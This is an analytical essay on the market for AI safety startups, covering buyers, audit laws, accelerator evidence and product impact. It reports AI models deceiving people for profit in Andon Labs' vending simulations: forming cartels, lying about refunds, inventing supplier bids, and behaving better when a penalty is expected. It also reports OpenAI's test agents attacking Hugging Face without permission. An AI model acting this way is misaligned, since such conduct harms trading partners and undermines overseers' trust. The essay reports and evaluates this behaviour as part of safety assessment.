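Businesses buy tools that show them which AI agents they are running and stop those agents from doing damage. Geordie, a London startup that sells such tools, raised a $30 million Series A in May 2026 at a valuation of about $180 million (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). Its software finds agents on employees' laptops, in the customer's own cloud and inside other firms' software. It lists the tools and data each agent can reach, and a separate module limits what the agents do.

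About 30 customers were using Geordie's software. One of them, the biotech company Owkin, discovered that it had three times as many agents as it had thought. Geordie said that Owkin also reduced its risk exposure by $12–13 million during a trial. That figure comes from Owkin's own method of measuring risk, so it is better evidence of why Owkin might buy the software than of what losses the software prevented.

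Trent AI, which also secures agents, raised a $13 million seed round, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup*. To show demand, the company cited Deloitte research in which 74% of companies planned to use agents within two years but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

These customers have good reason to protect their own data and systems, but much less reason to pay to find out whether the model behind their agents would help a stranger build a weapon. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal an externality. An example with invented numbers shows how externalities limit what a safety company can sell.

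Suppose a company expects to lose $500,000 a year because its agents leak data. A tool that halves the leaks is worth $250,000 to the company, so it would readily pay $100,000 for it. For another $50,000, the seller offers to study each new kind of failure and publish a fix for everyone who uses the same AI model. If the fixes save 1,000 companies $1,000 each, the service produces $1 million of benefit, 20 times its price. But no customer buys it, because each would gain only $1,000 and would get the fixes free if somebody else paid.

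Sellers sometimes publish such findings anyway, because doing so is good advertising. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on how criminals and others try to misuse its model Claude. The problem is worse for a catastrophe, because many of the people it would harm have never bought an AI product, and sellers can't charge them for protection.

### AI developers

A developer buys products that help it release and sell its models, such as tests, training scenarios and protection for model weights. If an outside tester finds before release that a model leaks passwords, the developer can fix the problem cheaply and avoid embarrassment.

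There is little public evidence of what developers pay for this work. Asymmetric Security, which raised $4.2 million, and Andon Labs show that developers are plausible customers, but neither example reveals contract prices or how much a developer can change the work it pays for.

Developers have less reason to pay for a test that might show their most profitable model is too dangerous to release, especially if they expect a competitor to release a similar one. Some will pay anyway because their staff care about the result or their lawyers fear a lawsuit. They have even less reason to pay for making a competitor's model safer, though the public would benefit just as much.

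### Governments

Governments are the natural buyers of protection that nobody would buy alone. A health ministry can justify paying for a network that tests sewage for viruses because it is responsible for the whole population, while a single resident would gain almost nothing by paying for one.

Governments often spend on defence first. A British government fund, for example, joined the $2.1 million round for the drone-software company Mutable Tactics. The fund invested in the company rather than buying its products, but with a government shareholder and armies as its most obvious customers, the company has good reason to build what soldiers ask for.

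A government has weaker reasons to pay for reducing harm that would fall mainly on other countries, or that would come long after its current ministers leave office. It may also not want to limit its own power. For example, an interior ministry might pay well for a system that detects attacks by monitoring everyone's messages, but nothing for cryptography that would stop officials from reading them.

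### Insurers and auditors

An insurer that covers damage by AI agents wants to know how likely that damage is, so it sets a safety standard, tests whether its customers meet it, and charges less to those that do. Customers can then lower their premiums by buying products that help them pass.

Ralston, the former Y Combinator president, writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that the AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for agents. He runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which has invested in the company, but he doesn't say how much.

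An insurer will pay to make accidents rarer, but it has no financial reason to reduce damage above its policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion. It can also exclude catastrophes from the policy.

Auditors need tools that collect evidence about whether a company has followed a law or standard. They have little reason to pay for a tool that looks for dangers the law or standard doesn't cover, because their client hasn't hired them to find those.

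### The case for selling safety

Ralston complains that parts of Silicon Valley treat safety as the enemy of progress, and he wants to fix this by making safety profitable. He points to air travel, which an estimated five billion passengers used in one year because decades of careful work had made it feel routine. He also points to cybersecurity, an industry he values at $300 billion, which lets companies do business online by giving customers a reason to trust them. He expects AI to stall without similar trust. He writes that investors in safety startups are chasing returns and help AI spread only as a side effect.

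Aviation is a better comparison for some AI risks than for others. Airline passengers care a great deal about safety because a crash could kill them, but a misused AI model may harm people who have no connection with the company that bought it. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, but customers presumably spend much of that $300 billion on protecting themselves.

Other supporters of safety startups argue on more practical grounds that a company whose customers stop paying learns something is wrong much sooner than a grant-funded researcher, who can spend years on a problem that hardly anyone has as long as a funder finds the idea convincing. They add that others can learn from the company's failure, while a research paper that nobody uses may go unnoticed.

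Products also spread more easily than papers, because an executive who has never heard of alignment research can still compare the price of a monitoring tool with the cost of an accident. Such a tool can be put in many places. When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can all check for fraud. A request to an AI system likewise passes through filters and monitoring software outside the developer's control, so a startup can add protection there without waiting for the developer to solve the problem inside the model.

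These arguments are strong for products whose buyers suffer the harm and can see it. Revenue shows that customers want a product, but not that it protects anyone else. Most supporters would probably accept this, and some openly say that markets underprice safety when no law requires it.

A company working on the most capable models may also have very few customers to learn from. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a federal AI bill called the FRONTIER Act, said it would regulate only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A startup with five such customers of equal size would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left. That makes it as dependent on one executive's opinion as a research group is on one grant-maker's.

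A company that tests AI models may have to criticise the developer it most depends on as a customer. Even without outside pressure, an honest tester could choose to look for faults the developer is likely to fix rather than ones that would delay a release. Selling to many ordinary businesses reduces this dependence, but those businesses rarely get enough access to a model to need its deepest faults explained.

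Revenue is also a poor measure of whether a product prevents rare disasters. Geordie wants customers to start reducing their risks within 24 hours of installing its software, so they can tell quickly whether it finds agents they had missed. A product that halves a 5% annual chance of an attack is harder to judge. A customer has an 86% chance of getting through three years unharmed without it and a 93% chance with it, so three quiet years don't show whether it worked. A useless competitor with better salespeople could easily have won the contract, and customers would find out only after an attack.

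Ralston accepts some of this. He thinks purely profit-driven companies are unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence, permanent dictatorship through surveillance, and the loss of any shared sense of reality. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address these. People can still disagree about how much useful work can be profitable. Ralston evidently thinks a lot of it can, since his fund has invested in companies working on biological threats and fact verification. It has also backed Chimera Cybersecurity, which sells to small businesses that better-funded security companies could easily neglect.

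### How demand changed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By September, the attack had helped set off a wider argument about AI safety. Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, suggested that anyone who doesn't work on policy or build the most advanced models could simply think of safety as a cybersecurity problem, and reported that the founders it interviewed saw it that way.

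Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said that attackers could now exploit a flaw within hours. Modal was using advanced models to find its own flaws, partly in place of expensive consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, a co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, said that continuous security monitoring had become cheap enough to be worthwhile. Both were speaking as buyers of security, whom safety startups have to persuade, but they are only two founders.

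The attack was only partly a cybersecurity problem. Hugging Face had weaknesses that the agents could exploit, and other companies can pay to find similar weaknesses in their own systems. But OpenAI's agents also attacked a company without permission. No product that Modal or Town might buy would correct that behaviour, although good security would limit the damage. Startups that follow demand from such companies will therefore do more to protect possible victims than to change how agents behave.

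They may also have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are very good at finding and repairing flaws. Newcomer expects cyber-defence to become a major line of business for both companies. On the day OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, led a separate session on the model's uses in cybersecurity. Newcomer also cites a report in The Information that companies were moving their security budgets from older software to AI tools. The Information traced this change to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in the spring.

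A startup can use the same models in its own product, but it then pays a competitor for the product's main component. Demand may also not last. One founder told Newcomer that many of the flaws these tools were repairing came from older systems, which suggests that spending could jump while companies fix old code and then fall.

Companies that supervise agents face similar competition. Microsoft, the business-software company ServiceNow and OpenAI all include agent oversight in larger packages. Geordie's chief executive, Henry Comfort, argues that customers use agents from several suppliers and need an independent view of them all. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but a buyer would have good reason to hesitate before relying solely on OpenAI to report its own agents' misbehavior. Comfort also told Kahn that the main threat to Geordie was larger competitors making effective use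 of their existing access to customers.

Some investors had stayed away from startups that build tools for running agents because they expected customers to build their own. But Newcomer reports that Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, bought Blaxel, which makes isolated environments where agents can run code. Newcomer heard that the price was roughly $300 million. Blaxel had raised $7.3 million in seed funding. One sale at an unconfirmed price doesn't establish a pattern, but investors who want large returns will probably remember it.

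### Laws that create customers

A law can require companies to buy safety products even if they have no commercial reason to. Illinois has passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire auditors. California has so far regulated the auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed on 6 July 2026 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
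| **California AB 1405** | Became law on 9 September 2026 | Auditors must register before they sell audits of compliance with state law | From 1 January 2029 |
| **California SB 813** | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Nobody has to buy anything; it sets up a voluntary system of independent assessment | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not law | Large developers would need annual audits | No date yet |

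Illinois's law goes further than similar laws in California and New York because it requires audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Two of the companies it covers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). They may believe in audits, or they may expect that a law they can accept will prevent a stricter one.

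The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large frontier developer as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is an earlier text of the bill and may differ in places from the version the governor signed. Very few companies meet both conditions. If ten did and each paid $5 million a year for audits, an invented but fairly generous price, auditors would earn $50 million a year in total. That could support several good small firms, but it is a poor market for investors who need one of their companies to sell for a billion dollars.

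The text also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The rules could also affect how safety startups raise money, because a startup that accepts an investment from an AI developer couldn't audit that developer. Trent AI's investors include OpenAI executives but not OpenAI itself, and the clause on financial interests doesn't mention executives' personal investments.

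California's registry law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors from evaluating their own work. A startup that designed a developer's monitoring system couldn't then audit it for compliance with California law. So a company may have to choose between selling a developer a safety product and auditing that product. Selling the product probably offers more room for growth, but audit customers are legally required to hire someone.

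Accounting firms may take much of the audit work. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants satisfy its rules on independence and reporting largely by following their profession's existing standards, while a startup has to meet the new rules directly. Large accounting firms also have long relationships with corporate boards. But the Illinois text requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, expertise that many accountants would need to find elsewhere. A startup that has it might do best by subcontracting to accounting firms or selling them tools.

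The paid audit in Illinois also leaves a large gap, because the auditor has no duty to decide whether a developer's framework for managing catastrophic risk keeps the danger acceptably low. Each developer writes its own framework, and the auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with it and with the law's other requirements. The auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls, which is useful, but a developer could still get a good report by following a weak framework.

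The FRONTIER Act would create customers for startups that can judge whether AI developers' frameworks are adequate. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require developers to hire licensed organisations to make this assessment, but only if they have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The newsletter's main worry is that too few organisations would qualify as assessors, and that the resulting queue would hold back new AI companies. A shortage would benefit any startup that obtained a licence, at least until others obtained one too.

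The same bill could also weaken the Illinois law, because as introduced it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including independent audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text wasn't available ten days later. Even if Congress replaces state rules, auditors might keep their customers, since the bill also requires audits. Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposal for mandatory government review of the most advanced models would be a greater threat to their business, because it could move part of the work into a federal agency.

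California may later require companies to buy audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she saw the state's two laws as a first step towards more required or expected audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so most audits in 2027 would be voluntary or required by other laws.

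Many businesses already pay outsiders to audit their AI systems voluntarily, CIO Dive reports. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, the White House accord that six large AI companies signed in September calls for independent external audits but isn't binding. A startup that wants to audit developers in 2028 will probably have to rely on voluntary audits for revenue until then. By the time it gets its first customer that is legally required to be audited, its main business may be checking chatbots for companies such as banks.

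## How much credit an accelerator deserves for its companies

Once a startup has paying customers, every program it went through can list it as a success. One program may have made the company possible, while another admitted founders who would have done well anyway. A program's additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the program.

A safety track could make a difference in four ways. It could persuade someone who would otherwise have taken a job to found a company, or help a company grow faster. It could steer founders towards a product that does more for safety. It could also show founders sooner that an idea is weak, so that they don't spend years on it.

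Programs most often publish the amount their graduates have raised, which doesn't establish any of these effects. Suppose ten graduates raise $20 million, and the same ten people would have raised $18 million on their own. The program added $2 million but will report $20 million. The total still includes money raised by a company that later abandons its safety product for advertising software. It is also lower when a founder drops a weak idea before raising money, though helping her do so may be the best thing the program did for her.

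Researchers estimate an accelerator's effect by comparing its founders with similar founders who didn't take part, because nobody can observe what the same founders would have done without the program. Applicants the program almost accepted make a good comparison group.

### Near the cut-off in Chile

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives founders about $40,000 and shared office space without taking equity. Outside judges scored the applications, and the program normally took the top 100 in each round. The company ranked 100th is probably no better than the one ranked 101st, so if companies just above the cutoff later do much better than those just below it, the program is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

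The data covered 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Participants overall were 5.6% more likely than other applicants to raise money afterwards. Near the cut-off, however, the researchers found no reliable effect of the cash and office space on fundraising, staff numbers or survival. The judges may simply have picked better companies, or companies near the cut-off may have benefited less than others. The study could also have missed a moderate benefit, because ranking above the cut-off raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. The program made exceptions, and some winners declined their places.

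Participants got cash and a desk, and two months in they could compete for a place in an "entrepreneurship school". The school held monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where founders set goals and had to account for their progress. It also gave them publicity and introductions to prominent visitors. Staff usually rejected anyone whose pitch scored below 3.6, so 8% of founders scoring between 3.1 and 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those scoring between 3.6 and 4.0.

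For companies near that line, the school raised the probability of further funding by 21%, tripled the average amount raised from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no detectable effect on survival. But only 59 of the 276 competitors attended, and two of the six main results became statistically insignificant when the researchers left out a single influential company. Leatherbee was on the program's advisory board during the research. The study is good evidence that advice and contacts can matter more than money, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

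### Nearly accepted in America

Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, obtained confidential records from four cohorts at three leading American accelerators in 2011 and 2012. They compared 45 accepted companies with 217 rejected ones that had reached the second-to-last round. The choice was evidently close, since one director described a meeting that lasted seven and a half hours. The accelerators hadn't ranked these applicants, so the researchers gave more weight to accepted companies that resembled rejected ones, and to rejected companies that resembled accepted ones.

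The table shows the estimated effect of taking part. The researchers agreed to hide the accelerators' names, so letters identify them.

| Cohort | Chance of still operating or having been acquired | Money raised | Web traffic after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B, 2012** | +26 percentage points | +171% | +917% |
| **E, 2012** | +32 percentage points | +47% | +705% |
| **X, 2012** | +35 percentage points | +47% | +88% |
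| **E, 2011** | +21 percentage points | No clear effect | −33% |

Accelerator E apparently did little for its companies' fundraising in 2011 and a good deal in 2012. Its directors thought the program had improved.

These gains could come from the accelerator's name instead of its teaching, if investors treat admission as a sign of quality. In that case, founders with no track record should gain most, because investors know least about them. But teams with an experienced founder gained more in fundraising, which suggests the programs taught something useful. Acceptance also led more founders to work full-time on their companies. That is the closest these results come to showing that a program draws people away from other jobs, though all these founders had already started a company.

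### Closing sooner

*How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (Yu, 2020) compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that hadn't attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. Yu's article for founders, *Accelerators: To Join Or Not To Join?*, says they are 150% more likely to go out of business and tend to close within a year of demo day. Yu thinks mentors and other founders help participants realise sooner that their company won't work.

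The accelerator companies also raised $9 million less on average in the three years or so after graduating. Yu attributes this to which founders join, since those who already have money and contacts are less willing to give up equity to get them. The same difference could explain some of the closures. However, Yu's results from a separate group of rejected applicants supported her main findings.

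Hallen and colleagues found the opposite effect on survival. The two studies cover different accelerators and use different comparison groups. Some founders may also give up because they were rejected, which would make the accepted companies look more likely to survive. So accelerators may well end weak ideas sooner, but the evidence is mixed.

*Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026), a newer and much larger study, may help explain the disagreement. It linked about 750,000 American startups to 329 accelerators and estimated how much better or worse each program's companies did than similar companies elsewhere, using a method that education researchers use to judge teachers. Most accelerators left their companies worse off than they would have been without one, while a few produced large gains. The best accelerators also led weak companies to close sooner.

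According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value*, 60% to 80% of programs do worse than no accelerator. The summary lists Y Combinator and Techstars among the best, along with Endless Frontier Labs, which Hegde, one of the researchers, founded and directs. The researchers checked their method against one large program's internal applicant data, but someone without a program in the ranking should repeat the analysis.

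### What carries over to a safety track

These studies give some support to the approach of 5050, which offers teaching and contacts but no money. They give less support to the idea that a track will succeed because its parent accelerator has. If one accelerator's results can change so much in a year, Entrepreneurs First's record is weak evidence of what def/acc achieved in its only known cohort.

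Some founders may also benefit more than others. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Some Founders in Startup Accelerators Do Better Than Others* reports Assenova and Chang's finding that accelerators "push up the ceiling" for founders with relevant knowledge without necessarily helping the rest. Someone who has run security programs might therefore gain more from a safety track than a researcher who has just finished a doctorate, even though the researcher needs more help.

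A bigger problem is that these studies measure funding, staff and web traffic, which would all rise if mentors persuaded a safety company to switch to a product that was easier to sell. None of them measured whether a program changed its companies' purpose. They also mostly cover people who already have a company or a definite plan for one. Comparing existing companies can't test Entrepreneurs First's main claim, which is that it creates founders.

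An AI safety company's early closure is also harder to interpret. The company may close because its product doesn't work or because buyers aren't worried yet, and a study like Yu's would treat both the same way.

### Andon Labs counted twice

When Seldon Lab advertised its second demo day, it said that its first batch, "including Andon Labs and Lucid Computing", had raised more than $10 million and had Anthropic and xAI as customers. Andon Labs had already been through Y Combinator, and its co-founder Petersson credits both Y Combinator's community and people in AI safety with finding it customers. Def/acc could also claim some credit for Workshop Labs, another company in Seldon's first batch, because Workshop Labs co-founder Rudolf Laine was in the def/acc cohort.

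Suppose a company would raise $1 million on its own, $3 million after a general accelerator, $2 million after a safety accelerator and $5 million after both. If it attends both, each program can truthfully report a graduate that raised $5 million. Adding the two reports gives $10 million, twice what the company raised.

More careful claims can still overlap. Without the general accelerator, the company would have raised $2 million instead of $5 million, so the general accelerator added $3 million. Without the safety accelerator, it would have raised $3 million, so the safety accelerator added $2 million. Both claims are correct, but they total $5 million, and the programs together added only $4 million. The extra million is counted twice because the company needed both programs to raise it.

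One fair way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each program adds when it comes first and when it comes second. This gives the general accelerator $2.5 million and the safety accelerator $1.5 million. If the company will attend the general accelerator anyway, a donor deciding whether to fund the safety accelerator should instead use the $2 million it adds when it comes second.

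Seldon has gone further than most programs in trying to separate out its own contribution. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked about counterfactual impact in a comment on its funding pitch, Seldon Labs co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies. That is less than 6% of the $10 million cited in its publicity. He also credited Seldon with Workshop Labs' successful funding round, which he said the company had confirmed independently, and with keeping out an investor who might have ruined a company's mission.

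Kran said Seldon had also helped companies re-register as public benefit corporations and supported product changes that made their missions more viable as businesses. He said it had less influence on their overall direction, because the founders had strong and usually good opinions. His figures are the organiser's own estimates, given on a fundraising page. Still, his admission about direction is believable, and it suggests that a program that selects committed founders may have little room to make them more committed.

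### What the founder gave up

Seldon says one of the most likely ways for a batch to fail is that its founders decide to join AI laboratories. That would be bad for the batch, but whether it would be bad for safety depends on what the founders would do there.

Petersson argues that technical people who care about AI safety should start companies, because they would have "much more counterfactual impact" than at a large lab. If they turn down a lab job, another good candidate will probably take it, but a company may never exist without its founder. He acknowledges that people can also do something original inside a lab, though he thinks the hierarchy makes this harder.

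His argument depends on how easily others could replace the founder in her old job. Suppose a researcher would do ten units of good at a laboratory over several years, and her replacement would do eight. If she leaves, two units are lost, ignoring whatever her replacement would otherwise have done. If her company has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of good and otherwise does none, it does five on average, so founding it is a net gain of three. But if she would have done independent research that nobody else would take up, all ten units are lost when she leaves, and founding the company is a net loss of five.

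The company may be replaceable too, since general accelerators already produce startups that monitor AI agents. If a competitor would have done half the good anyway, the company's contribution falls to 2.5 units, barely better than the laboratory job. A program that draws researchers into a crowded market could therefore report many new founders and still leave safety work worse off.

Founders can benefit from an accelerator even if their company fails. *Managerial Springboards* (González-Uribe, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) followed founders and employees of startups for up to seven years. People whose startups had attended accelerators were three times as likely to move into management as people at comparable startups, and they gained even when the startup failed. A second comparison, in a Colombian program that randomly assigned judges, some more generous than others, also found higher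 earnings. But most of the new managers went to established firms, so their management skills help safety only if they bring them back to safety work.

Other evidence on founders' later careers is less encouraging. In *Do Accelerators Influence Entrepreneurs’ Future Careers?*, Yu, Cohen and Hallen compared accepted and almost-accepted founders and found that some accelerators made founders more likely to start or join other companies, while others made them less likely to. An accelerator that helps a company therefore may not help its founder's later career.

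A researcher can keep her job during 5050, but would normally have to leave it before joining Entrepreneurs First. In both cases, the larger loss comes later, if she spends years on a company that does less good than her old job.

### A three-year test

A safety track could learn a good deal by following the people it almost admitted. Before making its final decisions, it would list the applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff and ask each what they would do if rejected. It would then record their jobs, companies, products, customers and funding every year for three years. Reviewers who didn't know which applicants were admitted could judge how closely each person's work still related to safety.

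Ideally, the program would fill its last few places by lottery among applicants it couldn't rank. That would remove most of the doubt about whether the admitted founders were better to begin with.

Earlier researchers ran into practical problems that a program could avoid by planning ahead. Many of the accelerators that Hallen and colleagues approached had kept no systematic records, and staff had to search old emails for lists of finalists. In Chile, only 9% of applicants answered a survey sent to all of them. A program could use its application form to ask for permission to contact applicants later. It could then pay them to reply and check public records for those who don't.

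Some rejected founders will join another program, as 15% did in the American study. The researchers should keep them in the rejected group, because some accepted founders would also have joined other programs if the track didn't exist. The comparison would then measure what the track adds to existing programs, which is what a funder needs to know.

Small cohorts are the main difficulty. If 30% of near misses and 60% of admitted applicants went on to found a safety company, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true figures were 30% and 40%, they would need about 350 in each. One cohort could reveal only a very large effect on people's careers, and would almost certainly be too small to show whether the track produces more of the rare companies that matter most. Several programs would have to ask the same questions and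 combine their answers.

Entrepreneurs First could still try a rough version of this with def/acc. The last founders joined by September 2024, so a three-year follow-up would end in September 2027. If the firm kept its list of finalists, it could trace most of them from public profiles in a few days. It may be too late, though, to learn reliably what they had planned to do if rejected.

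## Whether the companies' products reduce risk

Even if a program can prove that a company wouldn't exist without it, the company may not make anyone safer. A product reduces risk only if it works, somebody uses it, and using it changes a decision or prevents harm. It adds nothing if another supplier would have provided the same protection anyway. Any harm it causes, for example by helping a developer build a more dangerous model, also has to be subtracted from its benefit.

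A startup can accurately advertise many more detected errors than it is responsible for preventing. Suppose 200 companies use its monitoring tool. Without any tool, AI agents would make five damaging errors a year at each company, or 1,000 in all. The tool detects 600 of them in time, but staff act on only half of the warnings, so it prevents 300. If the companies would otherwise have used a competitor's tool that prevented 200, the startup's contribution is 100 prevented errors a year.

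If customers trust the tool enough to run 10% more agents than they would have with the competitor's, errors rise to 1,100. The tool prevents 330 of them, and 770 remain. With the competitor's tool, 800 would have remained, so the startup's contribution falls to 30 fewer errors.

### Grades of evidence

Companies rarely publish enough to fill in such a calculation. What they do publish varies a great deal in strength.

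| Grade | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The company or its investors say the product works | Nearly everything |
| **Use** | Identifiable customers use it or pay for it | Whether it works |
| **Test** | Someone outside the company finds that it works in controlled conditions | Whether it works in ordinary use |
| **Decision** | A record shows that a customer acted differently because of it | Whether the action reduced harm |
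| **Outcome** | An independent comparison finds less harm among users than among similar non-users | Whether another product would have done as well, and whether outsiders bore a cost |

Good test results often don't carry over to ordinary use. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an agent can show an ability in the laboratory and then struggle in a specific job. They cite a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which AI tools unexpectedly made software development tasks take longer.

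A company that protects against everyday fraud could reach the outcome grade within a year or two, but one that protects against catastrophes probably never will, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a reduction. For such a company, the best evidence anyone can reasonably ask for is a documented decision, such as a developer delaying a release because of a test.

### Andon Labs' simulated business

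Andon Labs, the Y Combinator graduate, is the easiest to examine because it publishes many of its results. Its best-known product, Vending-Bench, tests whether an AI model can run a simulated vending machine business for a long time without losing track of the task.

Early models often lost track. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they arrived and so couldn't restock the machine. After searching for a support team that didn't exist, it emailed notice that the business was closing. It later sent an urgent complaint about "unauthorized fees" after the closure.

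Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which is harder. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

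In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Each average covers only five runs, so the gap between the two Claude models means little. There are probably so few runs because each one takes thousands of messages. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

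A higher balance shows that a model is more capable, not that it is safer. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a rival test, points out that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. For safety, the useful part of Andon's work is its reading of the logs, which show how a model made its money.

Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and that Andon found none of the other misconduct. But Opus 4.8 also earned much less, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

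Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced 12 days later, partly returned to the earlier behaviour. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The difference is therefore only suggestive, and Andon cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

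It is uncertain how far this behaviour would carry over to a real business. The instructions make the bank balance the model's only goal, which few sensible employers would do. The models also often reason that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers weren't real. These conditions could make the models behave worse than they would in a real business, but the simulation could also make them behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because doing so might break the simulation's rules, and a model that behaves well only when it expects a penalty might behave worse where nobody is checking.

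Andon has tried to narrow this gap by having AI run real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. It has also let models run a café in Stockholm, where Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before GPT replaced it. Conditions in a real business are hard to reproduce exactly, so Andon now recreates them in simulations, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

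### Who uses the results

Among developers, Anthropic has the clearest record of using Andon's work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which describes Anthropic's testing of the model, lists Andon's external testing as part of the alignment assessment and Vending-Bench 2 separately among the capability tests. Anthropic also included Andon's testing in its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Google has reported Vending-Bench 2 scores for its own models, and LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists those scores with Anthropic's.

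In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the result of a round of Vending-Bench Arena, the version of Vending-Bench in which several models compete at one location, as advertising. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), he said GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds.

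It is harder to show that Andon changed what any developer did. Andon published its findings on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the days Anthropic published the models' system cards, and there is no public sign that the findings delayed or restricted either release. Anthropic may have considered the findings and reasonably decided that a simulated cartel did not justify holding back a model.

Anthropic's choice of how to train Claude is the best candidate for a decision that Andon's tests changed. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a secondhand summary of the release, reports that training in business skills had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty and that Anthropic therefore changed this training for Opus 4.8. Andon had already publicly reported such dishonesty, and its tests may well have helped prompt the change. But Anthropic runs many tests of its own, and the improvement evidently didn't carry over fully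 to Fable 5.

Andon's tests can also give the public a second opinion on a model's behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Within days Andon published a run in which Opus 5 invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Both reports could be accurate, because a model can be more honest on average and still cheat when its instructions reward only profit. A company about to let Opus 5 negotiate its contracts would want both results.

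Other researchers would probably have built a similar test eventually. *AutoVend* lists five other tests from 2026 in which agents run shops, including Merchant-Bench, StoreBench and RetailBench. They came about a year after the original Vending-Bench, and some may have borrowed from it, so Andon probably gave developers this kind of test at least a year sooner than they would otherwise have had it. It is less clear that anyone else would have checked the logs for lies and cartels.

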